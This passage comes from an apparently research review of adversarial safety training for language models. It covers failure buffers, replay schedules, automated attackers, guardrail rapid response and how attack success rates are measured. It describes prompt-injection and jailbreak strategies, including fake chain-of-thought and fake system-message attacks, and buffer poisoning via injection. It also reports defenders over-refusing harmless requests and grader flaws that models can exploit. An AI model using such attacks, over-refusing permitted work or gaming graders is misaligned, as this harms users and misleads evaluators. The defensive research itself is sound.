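| Llama, attacks on the current model | Usual | 29.2% | 31.9% | 23.5% |
| Llama, attacks on the current model | SecPO | 12.3% | 12.2% | 7.0% |
| Qwen, templates | Usual | 93.7% | 90.1% | 94.0% |
| Qwen, stored attacks from Llama | Usual | 60.9% | 46.5% | 6.5% |
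| Qwen, stored attacks from Llama | SecPO | 13.3% | 12.5% | 1.8% |

The last row is the best evidence so far that a frozen set of attacks can produce a defense against adaptive ones. The attacks had to be strong, and the training loss mattered a lot, since the genetic search still succeeded in 60.9% of cases with the usual loss. Saving attacks from the whole training run may also have helped, because the later ones had beaten a more robust defender than the earlier ones.

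The comparison doesn't show whether fresh attacks are better than stored ones, because the two models differ in size and ability. Training a second copy of the Llama model on the saved attacks would test this directly. TAP extends PAIR, so resisting it is only a modest step beyond resisting the training attacks. PISmith works quite differently, but the defender resisted it even better. The Qwen defender also resisted instructions written into images, although it had trained only on text. None of the 1,600 attempts per case succeeded against it, while at least 77% succeeded against the version trained on templates.

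The Llama results also show why an ASR needs to be reported with the number of attempts. Against fixed attacks, the template-trained defender failed in only 1.8% of cases, with six attempts allowed per case. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that would be about 0.3% per attempt, and 800 attempts would succeed 91% of the time. The number of attempts alone could therefore, in principle, explain the genetic search's 89.1%, but not PISmith's 95.1%, which took only 10 attempts per case. PISmith had found a type of injection that the templates didn't contain.

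### More attacks or more kinds of attack

Although stored attacks can be enough, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *PIPETTE* that storing more of them doesn't always work. They collected successful injections with two existing attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, trained agents on each collection, and tested the agents with three attacks that weren't in the training data. They compared the two attackers with their own, PIPETTE-Red. The table gives the highest of the three ASRs for each agent.

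| Model and attacker | Stored attacks | ASR after reinforcement learning | ASR after supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer | 4,282 | 27.5% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, PISmith | 7,132 | 47.5% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, PIPETTE-Red | 8,299 | 20.0% | 2.5% |
| Llama-8B, RL-Hammer | 1,671 | 25.0% | 15.0% |
| Llama-8B, PISmith | 1,783 | 27.5% | 20.0% |
| Llama-8B, PIPETTE-Red | 2,112 | 10.0% | 5.0% |

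On Qwen, PISmith broke twice as many training tasks as RL-Hammer and supplied two-thirds more attacks, but after reinforcement learning, the agent trained on PISmith's attacks was considerably weaker than the one trained on RL-Hammer's. In the other three comparisons between the two attackers, the results differ by only one or two of the 40 test cases, which is too small a difference to interpret.

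He et al. suspected that the additional attacks repeated the same few strategies. They had a language model describe how each successful injection redirected the agent, then compressed thousands of these descriptions into a short list of basic strategies. If an attacker keeps finding new strategies, its list should get better at explaining injections from other sources. The lists for RL-Hammer and PISmith soon stopped improving. PIPETTE-Red, which earns an extra reward when a successful attack uses a strategy that the current list can't explain, produced a list that kept improving.

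Training on PIPETTE-Red's attacks gave the lowest attack success rate in all four settings. Its attack collections were also the largest, so their variety may not be the only reason, but the PISmith result makes it unlikely that size alone explains the gain.

Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to jailbreaks in *Adversarial Déjà Vu*. They hypothesised that most new jailbreaks recombine skills from older ones. To test this, they extracted skills from 32 attack papers and compressed them into a dictionary. The more skills the dictionary covered, the better it explained attacks that weren't used to build it. They then trained defenders on many different combinations of these skills instead of on individual known attacks. The defenders resisted unseen attacks much better, including attacks over several turns, and over-refusal stayed low.

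An encoded prompt and a role-play prompt in a failure buffer could therefore be more useful if training also combined the two methods. A dictionary can cover new mixtures of known skills, but not a skill that nobody has used yet.

There is also some evidence that different families of jailbreak work in a similar way inside the model. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2026) reports that a direction in a model's internal activity, extracted from one class of jailbreaks, could be used to weaken attacks from quite different classes. Effective jailbreaks also tended to make the model represent the request as less harmful, so a defender that learned to keep recognizing the harm could resist several families at once. This might partly explain why the Lifelong Safety Alignment defender of Wang and colleagues also resisted known attacks that were not in its own attacker's collection. But the shared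 direction can't be the whole explanation, because AdvGame's Llama defender did so poorly on DAN.

### Teaching the reasons

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found a similar gap between a test and the behavior it was supposed to measure. Older Claude models misbehaved in a test built around fictional dilemmas. Training on cases like those in the test improved the models' scores but not their results in separate audits.

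Training generalized better when it taught the model reasons. In one version, the model learned to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, and its own misbehavior on the test fell to about zero, even though the test was a different task. Training on stories about AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why.

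These experiments tested choices the model made without an attacker searching for its weaknesses, so they don't show that reasons would protect it against adaptive jailbreaks. They do suggest pairing each failure in the buffer with an answer that explains what is harmful about the request and what the model can help with. If every failure comes with the same short refusal, the model can learn to produce that refusal whenever it recognizes a familiar prompt. An explanation may also apply to unfamiliar prompts.

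PIPETTE takes a related approach, training its agents to check before each action whether the latest data contains an attempt to redirect them and whether each planned tool call serves the user's goal. It also identifies which parts of an agent's answer to reinforce. With both additions, the Qwen agent completed 65.0% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks, compared with 59.8% after reinforcement learning on the same attacks without them.

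### Refusing too much

Over-refusal often has the same cause as failure on an unseen attack family. A defender that has learned to refuse stories will miss a harmful request in code, and it will also refuse to help a novelist. The attack success rate (ASR) measures only the first mistake, so a narrow defence can look better than it is.

AdvGame's Llama defender seems to have learned to refuse prompts based on the style of a jailbreak as well as its content. Its ASR on WildJailbreak fell to 6.4%, but it also answered fewer of the benchmark's harmless prompts, which imitate that style (69.9%, down from 98.8%). On XSTest, which uses short questions that merely sound dangerous, it answered slightly more than before (88.0%, up from 84.4%), so a developer who ran only XSTest would have missed the increase in refusals on WildJailbreak.

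Attacks are usually rare, so even a small increase in refusals can affect many people with harmless requests. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 requests are attacks. A defense that cuts the attack success rate from 20% to 5% prevents 1.5 harmful answers on average. If it also refuses an additional 2% of harmless requests, about 200 people don't get help. That tradeoff may be worth it when the attacks are about biological weapons, but probably not when they are about lock picking.

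Refusal is an even worse solution for prompt injection, because the user has done nothing wrong. The agent should ignore the injected instruction and finish the user's task. He et al. found that supervised training on stored injections lowered the Llama agent's success on ordinary tasks from 40% to about 16%. The low attack success rate after this training is therefore hard to interpret, because an agent that can't complete the user's task may not be able to complete the attacker's either.

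Wang and colleagues try to prevent this by giving AgentSafeEvo's defender one reward for staying safe and another for finishing the legitimate part of the task. Refusing an entirely harmful request earns both. Trained this way, the agent completed 66.5% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 53.6% for the original model. Choosing the version with the lowest ASR would have been a mistake. Changing how training weighted the tasks lowered the ASR on Agent-SafetyBench from 17.8% to 14.1%, but it also lowered accuracy on ALFWorld, a test of planning household tasks, from 43.7% to 29.1%.

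Chen and colleagues noticed over-refusal in commercial models too. Anthropic's Opus 5.0 completed 70.0% of the harmless tasks in AgentDyn, another agent benchmark, while GPT-5.5 completed 83.3%. They inspected the results and found that excessive refusals explained much of the shortfall. AgentDyn has only 60 such tasks, so the gap between the two models is eight tasks. Their own defender completed 43 tasks, as many as the Qwen model it was trained from.

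### Which failures to keep out of training

Once a failure is in the buffer, developers can no longer use it to test whether the defender generalizes. They can still use it to detect forgetting, but they must hold some failures out of training to run any of the four tests beyond the first.

Choosing test prompts at random from the buffer doesn't work well. If the attacker has written twenty versions of one role-play prompt, a random split will probably put some in training and some in the test, which will then mostly measure how well the defender handles close copies. It's better to hold out all the prompts for certain harmful goals and all the prompts from certain families. Mazeika and colleagues did this for goals in HarmBench. They set aside 100 of its 510 harmful requests for development and 410 for testing, and they don't allow training on the test requests or on requests with the same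 meaning. They also supply a separate judge for development, so that a method can't raise its score by exploiting the test judge's mistakes.

The held-out set also has to be large. If none of 40 independent attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 7%, using a 95% confidence limit. PIPETTE's Llama agent had this result under TAP (0 of 40). Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 attacks without a success, or more if many are similar.

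Using the held-out failures to choose between versions of the defender also makes them unreliable for measuring the chosen version's ASR. Suppose a developer saves 20 versions during training, all with a true ASR of 10%, and tests each on 40 held-out attacks. If the results are independent, there is about an 80% chance that the best-scoring version will fail on at most one attack and so appear to have an ASR of 2.5% or less. Early stopping, which Rice and colleagues found very effective, depends on this kind of choice, so the developer needs one held-out set for choosing when to stop and another for measuring the result.

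A developer who holds failures out knowingly leaves a weakness out of training. For a serious weakness, this would be hard to justify in a model that people are already using. The developer can block those attacks with a filter in the meantime. Another option is to test the defender on them first, add them to the buffer before release, and hold out a newly discovered family instead.

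## How should the buffer be refreshed?

A failure buffer goes out of date as the defender and its attackers change. Developers can respond in at least seven ways, some with much stronger evidence than others.

Some of the best evidence comes from guardrails that are trained classifiers, because developers can retrain a small one in hours. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) taught a guardrail to block whole classes of jailbreak after seeing one example of each. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail at the security company Sangfor that goes through a similar process whenever a new kind of attack gets past it.

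| Operation | Problem it addresses | Main cost | A method that uses it | Does an ablation test it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-score a case | Its priority describes an older defender | A new answer and a new judgment | Prioritized Level Replay | Yes, in games |
| Lower its priority with age | Outdated records crowd out new ones | Almost nothing | FreshPER | Yes, on agent tasks, with one run per setting |
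| Evict it when solved | Replay spends compute on mastered cases | Relapses can go unnoticed | Safety Self-Play, DACE | No |
| Rewrite it against the current model | The stored wording no longer works, but a similar one would | A new search for each case | R2D2 | Not separately |
| Generate variants | The model learns one wording | Writing and checking many prompts | Peng and colleagues' rapid response | Yes, in guardrails |
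| Add new discoveries | The buffer lacks a whole kind of attack | Running an attacker or monitoring users | Lifelong Safety Alignment | Only partly |
| Mix in ordinary or easy data | Over-refusal and lost skills | Longer training | Ming and colleagues' guardrail | Yes, for easy cases in guardrails |

Re-scoring and age decay can favor opposite cases. Prioritized Level Replay, by Jiang and colleagues, favors levels that have gone longest without being replayed, while FreshPER favors recent cases. Both rules can be right because the current agent makes a new attempt at each replayed level, while FreshPER replays what an earlier model wrote.

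### Why old answers lose value

FreshPER is short for Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay, which Ma and colleagues designed for language models that work over several turns, for example by searching the web. The buffer stores complete trajectories and gives each one the priority

$$p_i=\big(|r_i|+\epsilon\big)\,e^{-\Delta_i/\tau}$$

Here r is the trajectory's reward, ε is a small constant, Δ is the trajectory's age in training steps, and τ sets how quickly the priority fades. At the default τ of 500, the priority halves about every 347 steps.

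The exponential shape comes from importance sampling. The more the importance weights ρ of the stored answers vary, the fewer fresh answers they are worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+\mathrm{Var}(\rho)}\;\le\; n\,e^{-D}$$

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the current model's behavior has moved from the old model's. When D is 2, a thousand stored answers are worth at most 135 fresh ones. Ma and colleagues then assume that D grows by a constant amount per training step, so the bound decays as the answers age. They call this assumption a heuristic, and τ has to be tuned for each task.

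With FreshPER, a 7-billion-parameter model learning to answer questions by searching reached a peak accuracy of 74.2%, compared with 50.8% without replay and 33.6% with prioritized replay that ignored age. On the easier version of Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle with scores from −1 to 3, a much smaller model scored 2.30 with FreshPER, 0.49 without replay and −0.91 with prioritized replay that ignored age. On a navigation game shown as images, the success rate was 27% without replay and 63% with FreshPER. Gains were smaller on four other tasks. Replay gave little or no benefit on two others, one that the model learned quickly anyway and one on which it already scored above 93%.

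The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of age, because the version without age decay also used importance weights to correct for uneven sampling, which FreshPER by default did not. Every experiment used a single random seed, and the scores are peaks, which favor runs that fluctuate a lot. The paper reports peaks of 30.5% and 26.6% for a text version of the navigation game under what appear to be the same settings. That 3.9-point gap is larger than FreshPER's 0.8-point lead over training without replay on the same game.

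The Sokoban results for different values of τ are also hard to explain by age alone. The middle column below is calculated from FreshPER's drawing rule, assuming that age is measured in the same steps as the 400-step run.

| τ | Chance of drawing the oldest case, relative to a new one with the same reward, at the end of training | Peak score |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 62% | 2.30 |
| 1,000 | 79% | 1.50 |
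| 1,500 | 85% | −0.90 |
| No decay | 100% | −0.91 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that Sokoban needs fast decay because the model changes quickly. But raising the oldest case's relative chance of being sampled from 79% to 85% seems unlikely to turn a good result into a complete failure. Some of the difference probably comes from unstable training, which repeated runs would reveal. The order changed on the text navigation game, where τ = 1,000 did best and τ = 500 did worst. Adding importance weights there raised peak performance only from 26.6% to 28.1%, but it prevented a decline late in training.

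FreshPER would need changes to work with a failure buffer. Its priority grows with the size of the reward, so if a safe answer earns 1 and an unsafe one earns 0, it will replay almost nothing but safe answers. The search task also uses rewards of 1 and 0, so FreshPER was mostly replaying successes there.

The argument for age decay applies to stored answers but not to stored prompts. A two-year-old jailbreak that still works is as dangerous as one from yesterday, so old prompts should be retested rather than ignored. Howe and colleagues' pool favors recent attacks, but they did not test the effect of that choice. Age decay suits an attacker's buffer better, and Active Attacks goes further by clearing that buffer after each patch.

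Another obstacle is that, for most of FreshPER's tasks, Ma and colleagues turned off the penalty for moving away from the original model, because it worked badly with old data. Safety training often relies on that penalty to preserve ordinary abilities, so a developer who removed it would need to watch for over-refusal and lost skills.

### Reusing the prompt and writing a new answer

*Prompt Replay* (Baroian and Berger, 2026) avoids outdated answers by storing only prompts. It trains models on math problems with GRPO. A problem enters the buffer if the model solves it between 25% and 75% of the time, and problems closest to 50% are reused first. After each use, a problem can't be reused for 10 training steps, and it leaves the buffer after 15 reuses. Up to three-quarters of each batch comes from the buffer and the rest from the full dataset. Measuring the pass rate takes no extra compute,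 since training already generates 16 answers per problem.

Prompt Replay worked as intended at first. Fewer problems had a pass rate of zero, the average advantage was larger, and accuracy on six math benchmarks rose faster than with ordinary GRPO. But accuracy then leveled off early. In two of the three experiments, ordinary GRPO ran for longer and leveled off about 2 points higher. Baroian and Berger suspect that their settings reused a few problems too often, which led to overfitting, but they lacked the compute to try many alternatives.

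Baroian and Berger compared cooldowns of 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps on a small Qwen2.5-Math model and found little difference. They were suspicious of this result, so they trained the same model on an identical set of 32 problems at every step. It did about as well as a model trained on the full set of 13,000. Earlier work had found that Qwen2.5 models can improve at math even when the rewards are random, so they declared the cooldown test invalid. They also didn't separately test the preference for problems with a 50% success rate, so the early gains could come mostly from avoiding impossible problems rather than from ranking the rest.

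The cooldown is easy to copy in safety training, but it limits how much a small buffer can supply. With a 10-step cooldown, each prompt can appear at most once every 11 steps, so the 80 prompts in Safety Self-Play's buffer could supply only about seven prompts per step.

Copying the pass-rate limits is more dangerous. An attack that works one time in five has a pass rate of 80%, so Prompt Replay would drop it from the buffer. Dropping a math problem does little harm because it is still in the full dataset and will come up again, but a jailbreak found by luck may exist nowhere else. The limits also exclude attacks that succeed more than 75% of the time, the ones a developer most needs to fix.

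### Replaying successes

In *RLEP*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) store only correct answers. They first train a model on math problems for 400 steps and have it write 64 answers to each problem. Then they restart training from the original model, using GRPO to compare 16 new answers to each problem with two stored correct ones.

RLEP's second run matched the first run's best score on AIME 2024, a competition test, after 135 steps instead of 380, and its peak was 39.9% instead of 38.2%. On AMC 2023, accuracy rose from 77.0% to 82.2%. These tests have only 30 and 40 problems, so the improvements in final accuracy are uncertain. RLEP also doesn't save compute overall, because the stored answers come from a complete earlier run.

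Adding failed answers to the buffer gave no measurable improvement. Zhang and colleagues think this is because mistakes differ so much between models and stages of training that avoiding old ones teaches the current model little. This is a reason not to store a defender's old unsafe answers, but it isn't evidence against storing the prompts.

The defender's stored safe answers could help with attacks that always succeed, which otherwise give GRPO nothing to learn from. If two safe answers are added to 16 unsafe ones, each safe answer gets an advantage of about +2.83 and each unsafe one about −0.35, so training can start to change the defender's behavior. The closest safety experiment is CoER's final stage, which used supervised training on safe runs by stronger models rather than the defender's own.

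Choosing a successful response is also harder in safety training than in math, where a correct answer has to solve the problem. A blunt refusal can pass a safety judge without being a good response.

### Turning one failure into many

Peng and colleagues assumed that no defense will stop every jailbreak, so developers should get better at reacting to the ones that appear. In their rapid-response method, a language model summarizes the strategy behind a successful jailbreak, then applies it to a different harmful goal. The model makes 1,000 attempts for each strategy. In the version that worked best, they train a guardrail on the resulting prompts and ordinary user requests, then adjust its threshold so that it refuses about as many requests as before.

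The evaluation covered three language models and six kinds of jailbreak, with different harmful goals for training and testing. With one observed example of each kind, the retrained guardrail cut the average attack success rate by 99.6% on new attacks of the same kind. On modified versions, such as a cipher attack that switched to Morse code, it cut the rate by 93.6%.

The variants accounted for much of this. In a separate test with one example per strategy, the attack success rate averaged 12% when the guardrail trained on copies of the observed jailbreaks and about 1.3% when it trained on the full set of variants. Both training sets were the same size, so the gain came from variety, not extra training. Using a more capable model to write the variants also helped, but less consistently.

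However, the modified attacks were related to those used in training, and nobody adapted them to the finished guardrail. The experiment also assumes that the developer finds out about a jailbreak after it succeeds. Peng and colleagues point out that this is too late if one harmful answer can do great damage.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a more realistic test. The company took about 16,000 prompts from human red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to break a system, and split them into an earlier and a later half. Training on variants of the earlier attacks cut the success rate of the later ones from 11% to 0.53%. Splitting by time is better than splitting at random because attackers can change their methods in between. But all the prompts came from the same red-teaming data, so some people probably contributed to both halves. Wrongly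 blocked requests also rose from 17.9% to 21.5% on one set of biology questions, though Anthropic thinks more harmless biology examples could fix this.

Sangfor's system repeats the process for every new threat. After people confirm a failure and supply at least 30 examples, language models write about 4,000 harmful and harmless prompts in the same style or on the same subject. The current guardrail then judges each prompt eight times. A prompt counts as hard if the guardrail gets it wrong even once or if the guardrail's average confidence is 80% or less. Ming and colleagues keep every hard prompt and a sample of the easy ones, taking more from whichever category, harmful or harmless, the guardrail already handles better.

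The tests of this choice used gambling requests, where the old guardrail missed many harmful prompts, and role-play attacks, where it blocked too many harmless prompts. The results are F1 scores, which fall when the guardrail misses an attack or blocks something harmless.

| Training cases kept | Gambling: cases | Gambling: F1 | Role-play: cases | Role-play: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4,000 | 97.3 | 4,000 | 98.5 |
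| Hard cases only | 2,080 | 90.1 | 1,674 | 89.4 |
| Hard cases, with more easy ones from the weaker side | 2,980 | 94.0 | 2,368 | 97.3 |
| Hard cases, with more easy ones from the stronger side | 2,740 | 98.6 | 2,235 | 98.4 |

This is some of the most direct evidence in safety training against replaying only failures. If most of a guardrail's errors are missed attacks, its hard cases are mostly attacks, and training on those alone pushes it toward blocking everything similar. The amount of data doesn't explain the whole effect, since the third version used more cases than the fourth and did worse on both threats. But these results come from a classifier that labels prompts, and a defender that writes answers might need a different mixture.

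Between April and June 2026, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats, each in 16 to 24 hours. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data. The models that write the variants were weak in that language, and variants can only cover what those models can produce.

Other projects focus on finding the failures. Piet, Chow and Alrashed (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, found that detectors trained once eventually fail as attacks change. A detector could keep up with jailbreaks that work for many different requests by learning from its own labels, because those jailbreaks changed slowly enough. They also built a monitor that checks whether a suspicious text makes a model comply with requests already known to be harmful. The monitor missed more attacks than the trained detector but caught some new ones that the detector missed. In *DARWIN* (2026), a guardrail trains continuously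 on examples from an evolving attacker. It caught an average of 95.0% of unsafe cases across nine benchmarks.

Developers can also respond to new attacks without retraining. *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (2025) stores attacks paired with safe responses and places relevant examples in the model's context. A fixed set of examples failed against a new attack, but a few examples of that attack lowered its success rate. This method could protect users while developers retrain the model, which is slower.

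Attackers can manipulate a buffer filled with whatever users send. *Rapid Poison* reports that attackers can use prompt injection to insert harmful training examples into a rapid-response system, causing its guardrail to block harmless requests or let certain jailbreaks through. Ming and colleagues keep human confirmation partly to make such poisoning harder.

### Detecting the return of solved attacks

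Evicting solved cases, as Wang and colleagues do in Safety Self-Play, removes the tests that would show if the model starts failing them again. Fatemi proposes moving solved problems to a separate pool and occasionally retesting the model on a small random batch from it. If the model still solves a problem, it stays in the pool and isn't used for training. If the model fails, the problem returns to the main buffer. A second pool does the same for problems that the model never solves.

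An illustration with invented numbers shows how many relapses such a pool might miss. Suppose it contains 1,000 solved attacks, and in each round 2% of those still solved start working again. The developer then re-tests a random 10% of the pool and repairs every relapse found. If U is the number of undetected relapses left after a round, N the size of the pool, ρ the relapse rate and q the share re-tested, U settles where

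$$U=(1-q)\big[U+\rho(N-U)\big]\quad\Rightarrow\quad U=\frac{(1-q)\rho N}{1-(1-q)(1-\rho)}$$

With these numbers, about 170 attacks work again just before each re-test. The re-test catches 17 of them and misses the other 153. The table also shows a larger re-test and a different way of choosing cases.

| Cases re-tested per round | How the developer chooses them | Relapses caught per round | Relapses left undetected |
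|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | At random | 17 | 153 |
| 100 | Longest since last test | 18 | 85 |
| 300 | At random | 19 | 45 |
| 300 | Longest since last test | 20 | 24 |

Increasing the number of random re-tests from 100 to 300 per round cuts undetected relapses by about 70%, but the number caught each round rises only from 17 to 19, because in the long run the developer can only catch relapses as fast as they occur. A developer who steadily repairs 17 cases per round could therefore still have a large backlog of undetected relapses. The share of random re-tests that fail is more informative, since it falls from 17% with 100 re-tests to about 6% with 300.

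Random selection leaves some cases untested for many rounds, so re-testing the longest-waiting cases first removes almost half the backlog without any extra re-tests. Fatemi also suggests ordering the pools by when each problem was last tested, which would make these cases easy to find. Without re-testing, half of the 1,000 attacks would be working again after about 34 rounds.

The illustration overstates how reliably re-tests catch relapses. If a relapsed attack works only half the time and each re-test uses one answer, re-testing a random 10% of the pool catches relapses no faster than re-testing 5% would with perfect detection, and the backlog grows to about 275. But real relapses probably come in groups. If 20 versions of one role-play attack all start working again, a random tenth of the pool has about an 88% chance of including at least one. The developer could then test the other 19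 immediately.

The true relapse rate is unknown, and the SEAS results suggest it may be much lower than 2%. Developers can estimate it by re-testing a few hundred old attacks after each round for a while, then choose how many to test routinely.

Another option is never to evict anything. Sangfor trains each new guardrail from the base model on all the cases it has kept so far. The guardrail's F1 on attacks in classical Chinese was 96.7 in the version trained to catch them and 96.2 five versions later. The system also blocks automatic release if F1 on any earlier threat has dropped by more than 5 points since the previous version. However, five successive drops of 4 points would all pass and add up to 20. Comparing each new version with the best earlier score would catch this gradual decline.

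### A refresh procedure

The steps below are for a defender that trains in rounds. "Tested in safety training" means an experiment varied the step, or something close to it, in a defender or guardrail. "Tested elsewhere" means the experiment used other tasks, and "reasoned" means the step is based on argument.

1. Judge each new failure a second time before storing it, and have a person read some cases from every new family. *Tested elsewhere.* Correcting wrong labels gave small gains in search models.
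2. Store the prompt, its attack family, its past results and the date of its last test. For agents, also store what is needed to restore the task. *Reasoned.*
3. Write variants of each confirmed failure with different harmful goals, along with harmless requests in the same style. *Tested in safety training* for the variants, in guardrails.
4. Use the stored attacks as starting points for a new search against the current defender. *Tested in safety training*, but only in part: Chen and colleagues' searched attacks gave far better protection than simple templates, and nobody compared them with older searched attacks.
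5. Build each batch from new failures, stored failures, cases the defender already handles and ordinary requests. *Tested in safety training.* Adding stored failures helped in Safety Self-Play and DACE, and adding easy cases helped at Sangfor. The best proportions are unknown.
6. Give about a tenth of the replay places to the cases that have waited longest for a test. *Tested elsewhere*, in Prioritized Level Replay. A cooldown between uses is also sensible, but its only test was invalid.
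7. If a case still fails after many replays, check the judge's verdict. If the failure is real, add a few good answers for the defender to learn from. *Tested elsewhere* for the added answers, on math problems in RLEP.
8. After several safe answers to an attack, move it to an archive instead of deleting it. Re-test part of the archive every round, starting with the cases that have waited longest, and check the whole family when one fails. *Reasoned.*
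9. Before release, compare the defender's results on every attack family, and on harmless requests, with the best results of any earlier version. *Reasoned.* Use attacks from outside the buffer as well, since the archive can only reveal the return of known ones.

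## What do AI companies do with the failures they find?

OpenAI's account of GPT-Red describes in detail how the company finds attacks but is much vaguer about how it stores and reuses them. Microsoft's earlier *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes a slower, partly manual version, a "break-fix" cycle that turned red-team findings into new training data over several rounds. Harmful answers to the red team's own prompts fell by 75% on average.

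### Keeping GPT-Red's attacks varied

GPT-Red started from the weights of GPT-5.5 and trained against a group of defenders that included OpenAI's earlier models, up to GPT-5.5 itself. Wallace and colleagues say the defenders learned at the same time as the attacker, so it is unclear whether the older models stayed frozen, like the historical opponents in CoER, or only served as starting points. Their paper doesn't mention training defenders against saved earlier attackers, which ARLAS does to try to prevent forgetting.

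The group of defenders serves mainly to make the attacks more varied. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of strategies. With several defenders that are robust to different attacks, it has to find each one's weaknesses. Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine frozen models, then tried the attacks it had found for each model on the other eight, and many didn't transfer. An attack stored in a failure buffer because it worked on last year's model therefore needs to be retested before anyone treats it as a failure of this year's.

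Wallace and colleagues also trained an attacker without training its defender. It did worse against models it hadn't practiced on and was more likely to repeat itself. Tava found that attacks become less varied even when the defender is learning. The GPT-Red results don't show whether training against several defenders prevents this or only delays it, because Wallace and colleagues judged variety by reading the attacks. OpenAI had earlier tried a more direct way to keep attacks varied. *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes an attacker that earned extra reward for differing from its own past attempts, which requires keeping a record of them.

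In one experiment relevant to forgetting, Wallace and colleagues saved attackers and defenders at several points in a smaller training run and played them against each other. Later attackers were almost always better against every defender, old or new, so the attacker wasn't losing its earlier skills. These matches could also show whether later defenders had become vulnerable to early attackers again, but they discuss only the attackers' results, and the early attackers were weak anyway.

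### Which attacks reached GPT-5.6

OpenAI finished training GPT-Red before using it to write prompt injections for GPT-5.6's reinforcement learning. GPT-5.6 therefore seems to have trained against a frozen attacker, like those in the AdvGame and AgentSafeEvo comparisons, though a far stronger one. OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether GPT-Red tested its drafts on the current version of GPT-5.6 during training or wrote all of its attacks beforehand against older models. If it wrote them beforehand, the attacks would have become steadily more outdated as GPT-5.6 trained.

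Wallace and colleagues describe how they selected indirect prompt injections, the kind planted in web pages or tool outputs. They ran each attack several times against a defender and ranked the attacks by average success. They then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing.

This is nearly the opposite of replaying the hardest cases first, and it worked reasonably well. OpenAI also held out one dataset from each domain, such as web search, and all agentic coding tasks. By the end of training, GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each held-out set, and 89% in the best case. So training on weaker attacks can teach some resistance to stronger ones. It may even be more efficient than training on the strongest attacks if those succeed almost every time, since reinforcement learning would then have few safe answers to reward. But OpenAI chose the split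 to make the test hard, and didn't train a second model on the stronger half for comparison.

### What "six times fewer failures" means

OpenAI also uses the term prompt injection when a user tries to override instructions that have priority over their own, for example by getting the model to reveal a PIN that the developer told it to keep secret. It calls this direct prompt injection. In its July 2026 announcement of GPT-Red, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of the GPT-5.6 family, had six times fewer failures on the company's hardest benchmark for direct prompt injection than "our best production model from just four months earlier."

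OpenAI doesn't name the older model. The Hacker News (2026) identified it as GPT-5.5, and the figure is now often repeated as a comparison with that model. But a model older than GPT-5.5 would fit the description better, because OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) is dated April 23, less than three months before the announcement.

The benchmark is also unnamed, and the sixfold improvement is hard to interpret without knowing which test it comes from. GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks. If the claim refers to those, the older model failed on about 0.3%, and both models were already very hard to beat. The claim may instead refer to "fake chain-of-thought" attacks, which imitate the model's private reasoning so that it treats the attacker's plan as its own. GPT-5.6 resists 95.9% of these, so a sixfold improvement would mean that the older model failed on about a quarter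 of them.

The GPT-Red paper lists six direct test sets, and the unnamed benchmark may be one of them:

| Test set | Where the attacks came from |
|---|---|
| Fake chain-of-thought | An attacker that specialized in this method |
| System overrides | An attacker that specialized in fake conversations with fake system messages |
| Multi-defender | An attacker trained against ten strong defenders |
| Edge cases | An attacker that specialized in odd formatting, other languages and ambiguous rules |
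| Assorted | Earlier self-play runs, frozen attackers and repeated sampling |
| Tensor Trust | People playing an online game |

Only the last set comes from outside OpenAI. Wallace and colleagues describe the attacks in the other five as new, but acknowledge that the machine-written tests are closer to the model's training data. The tests and the training data therefore overlap in style. OpenAI has not disclosed whether they share any individual prompts. Shared prompts are most likely in the assorted set, because OpenAI had been training its models on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors for several releases.

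Some of the edge cases also exploit flaws in the grading code rather than in the model. In one example, the developer's instructions forbid certain symbols, the user asks for a reply in Chinese, and the grader counts the Chinese characters as a violation. A model can learn to avoid such failures without becoming safer. OpenAI later revised its direct tests to remove ambiguity and make the grader harder to exploit, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

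### What still gets through

Indirect injections succeed much more often. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (TechRepublic, 2026) reports that GPT-Red succeeded slightly more often against the flagship, Sol (3.77% on average), than against the cheaper Terra (3.32%) or Luna, the smallest of the three (2.94%).

These rates also make the danger look smaller than it is, because OpenAI divides the number of successful attacks by the number of times the attacker queried the defender. If GPT-Red sent 50 queries in every scenario and one worked each time, it would have broken every scenario, but the reported ASR would be 2%.

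Gray Swan, an outside company that tests AI systems by attacking them, selected 1,810 injections from its public competitions in early 2026. It estimated that 15 attempts per scenario would produce at least one success against GPT-5.6 Sol 27.0% of the time. The same model had resisted every attack in a set that people wrote for a 2025 competition, apart from one that the grader had scored wrongly. The older, fixed attack set again made the model look safer than newer attacks did.

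OpenAI continued the GPT-Red approach with its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the failure rate on GPT-Red's indirect attacks fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, an 18-fold improvement. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the estimated failure rate over 15 attempts fell about threefold, from 27.0% to 8.5%. Part of the gap between these improvements arises because the first test measured single queries and the second measured 15 attempts. But converting Gray Swan's figures to single attempts, assuming the attempts are independent, still gives only about a 3.5-fold improvement. A likelier explanation is that the model improved most against the attacker whose methods it had practiced on. Gray Swan tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled, so even the smaller improvement may not come entirely from training.

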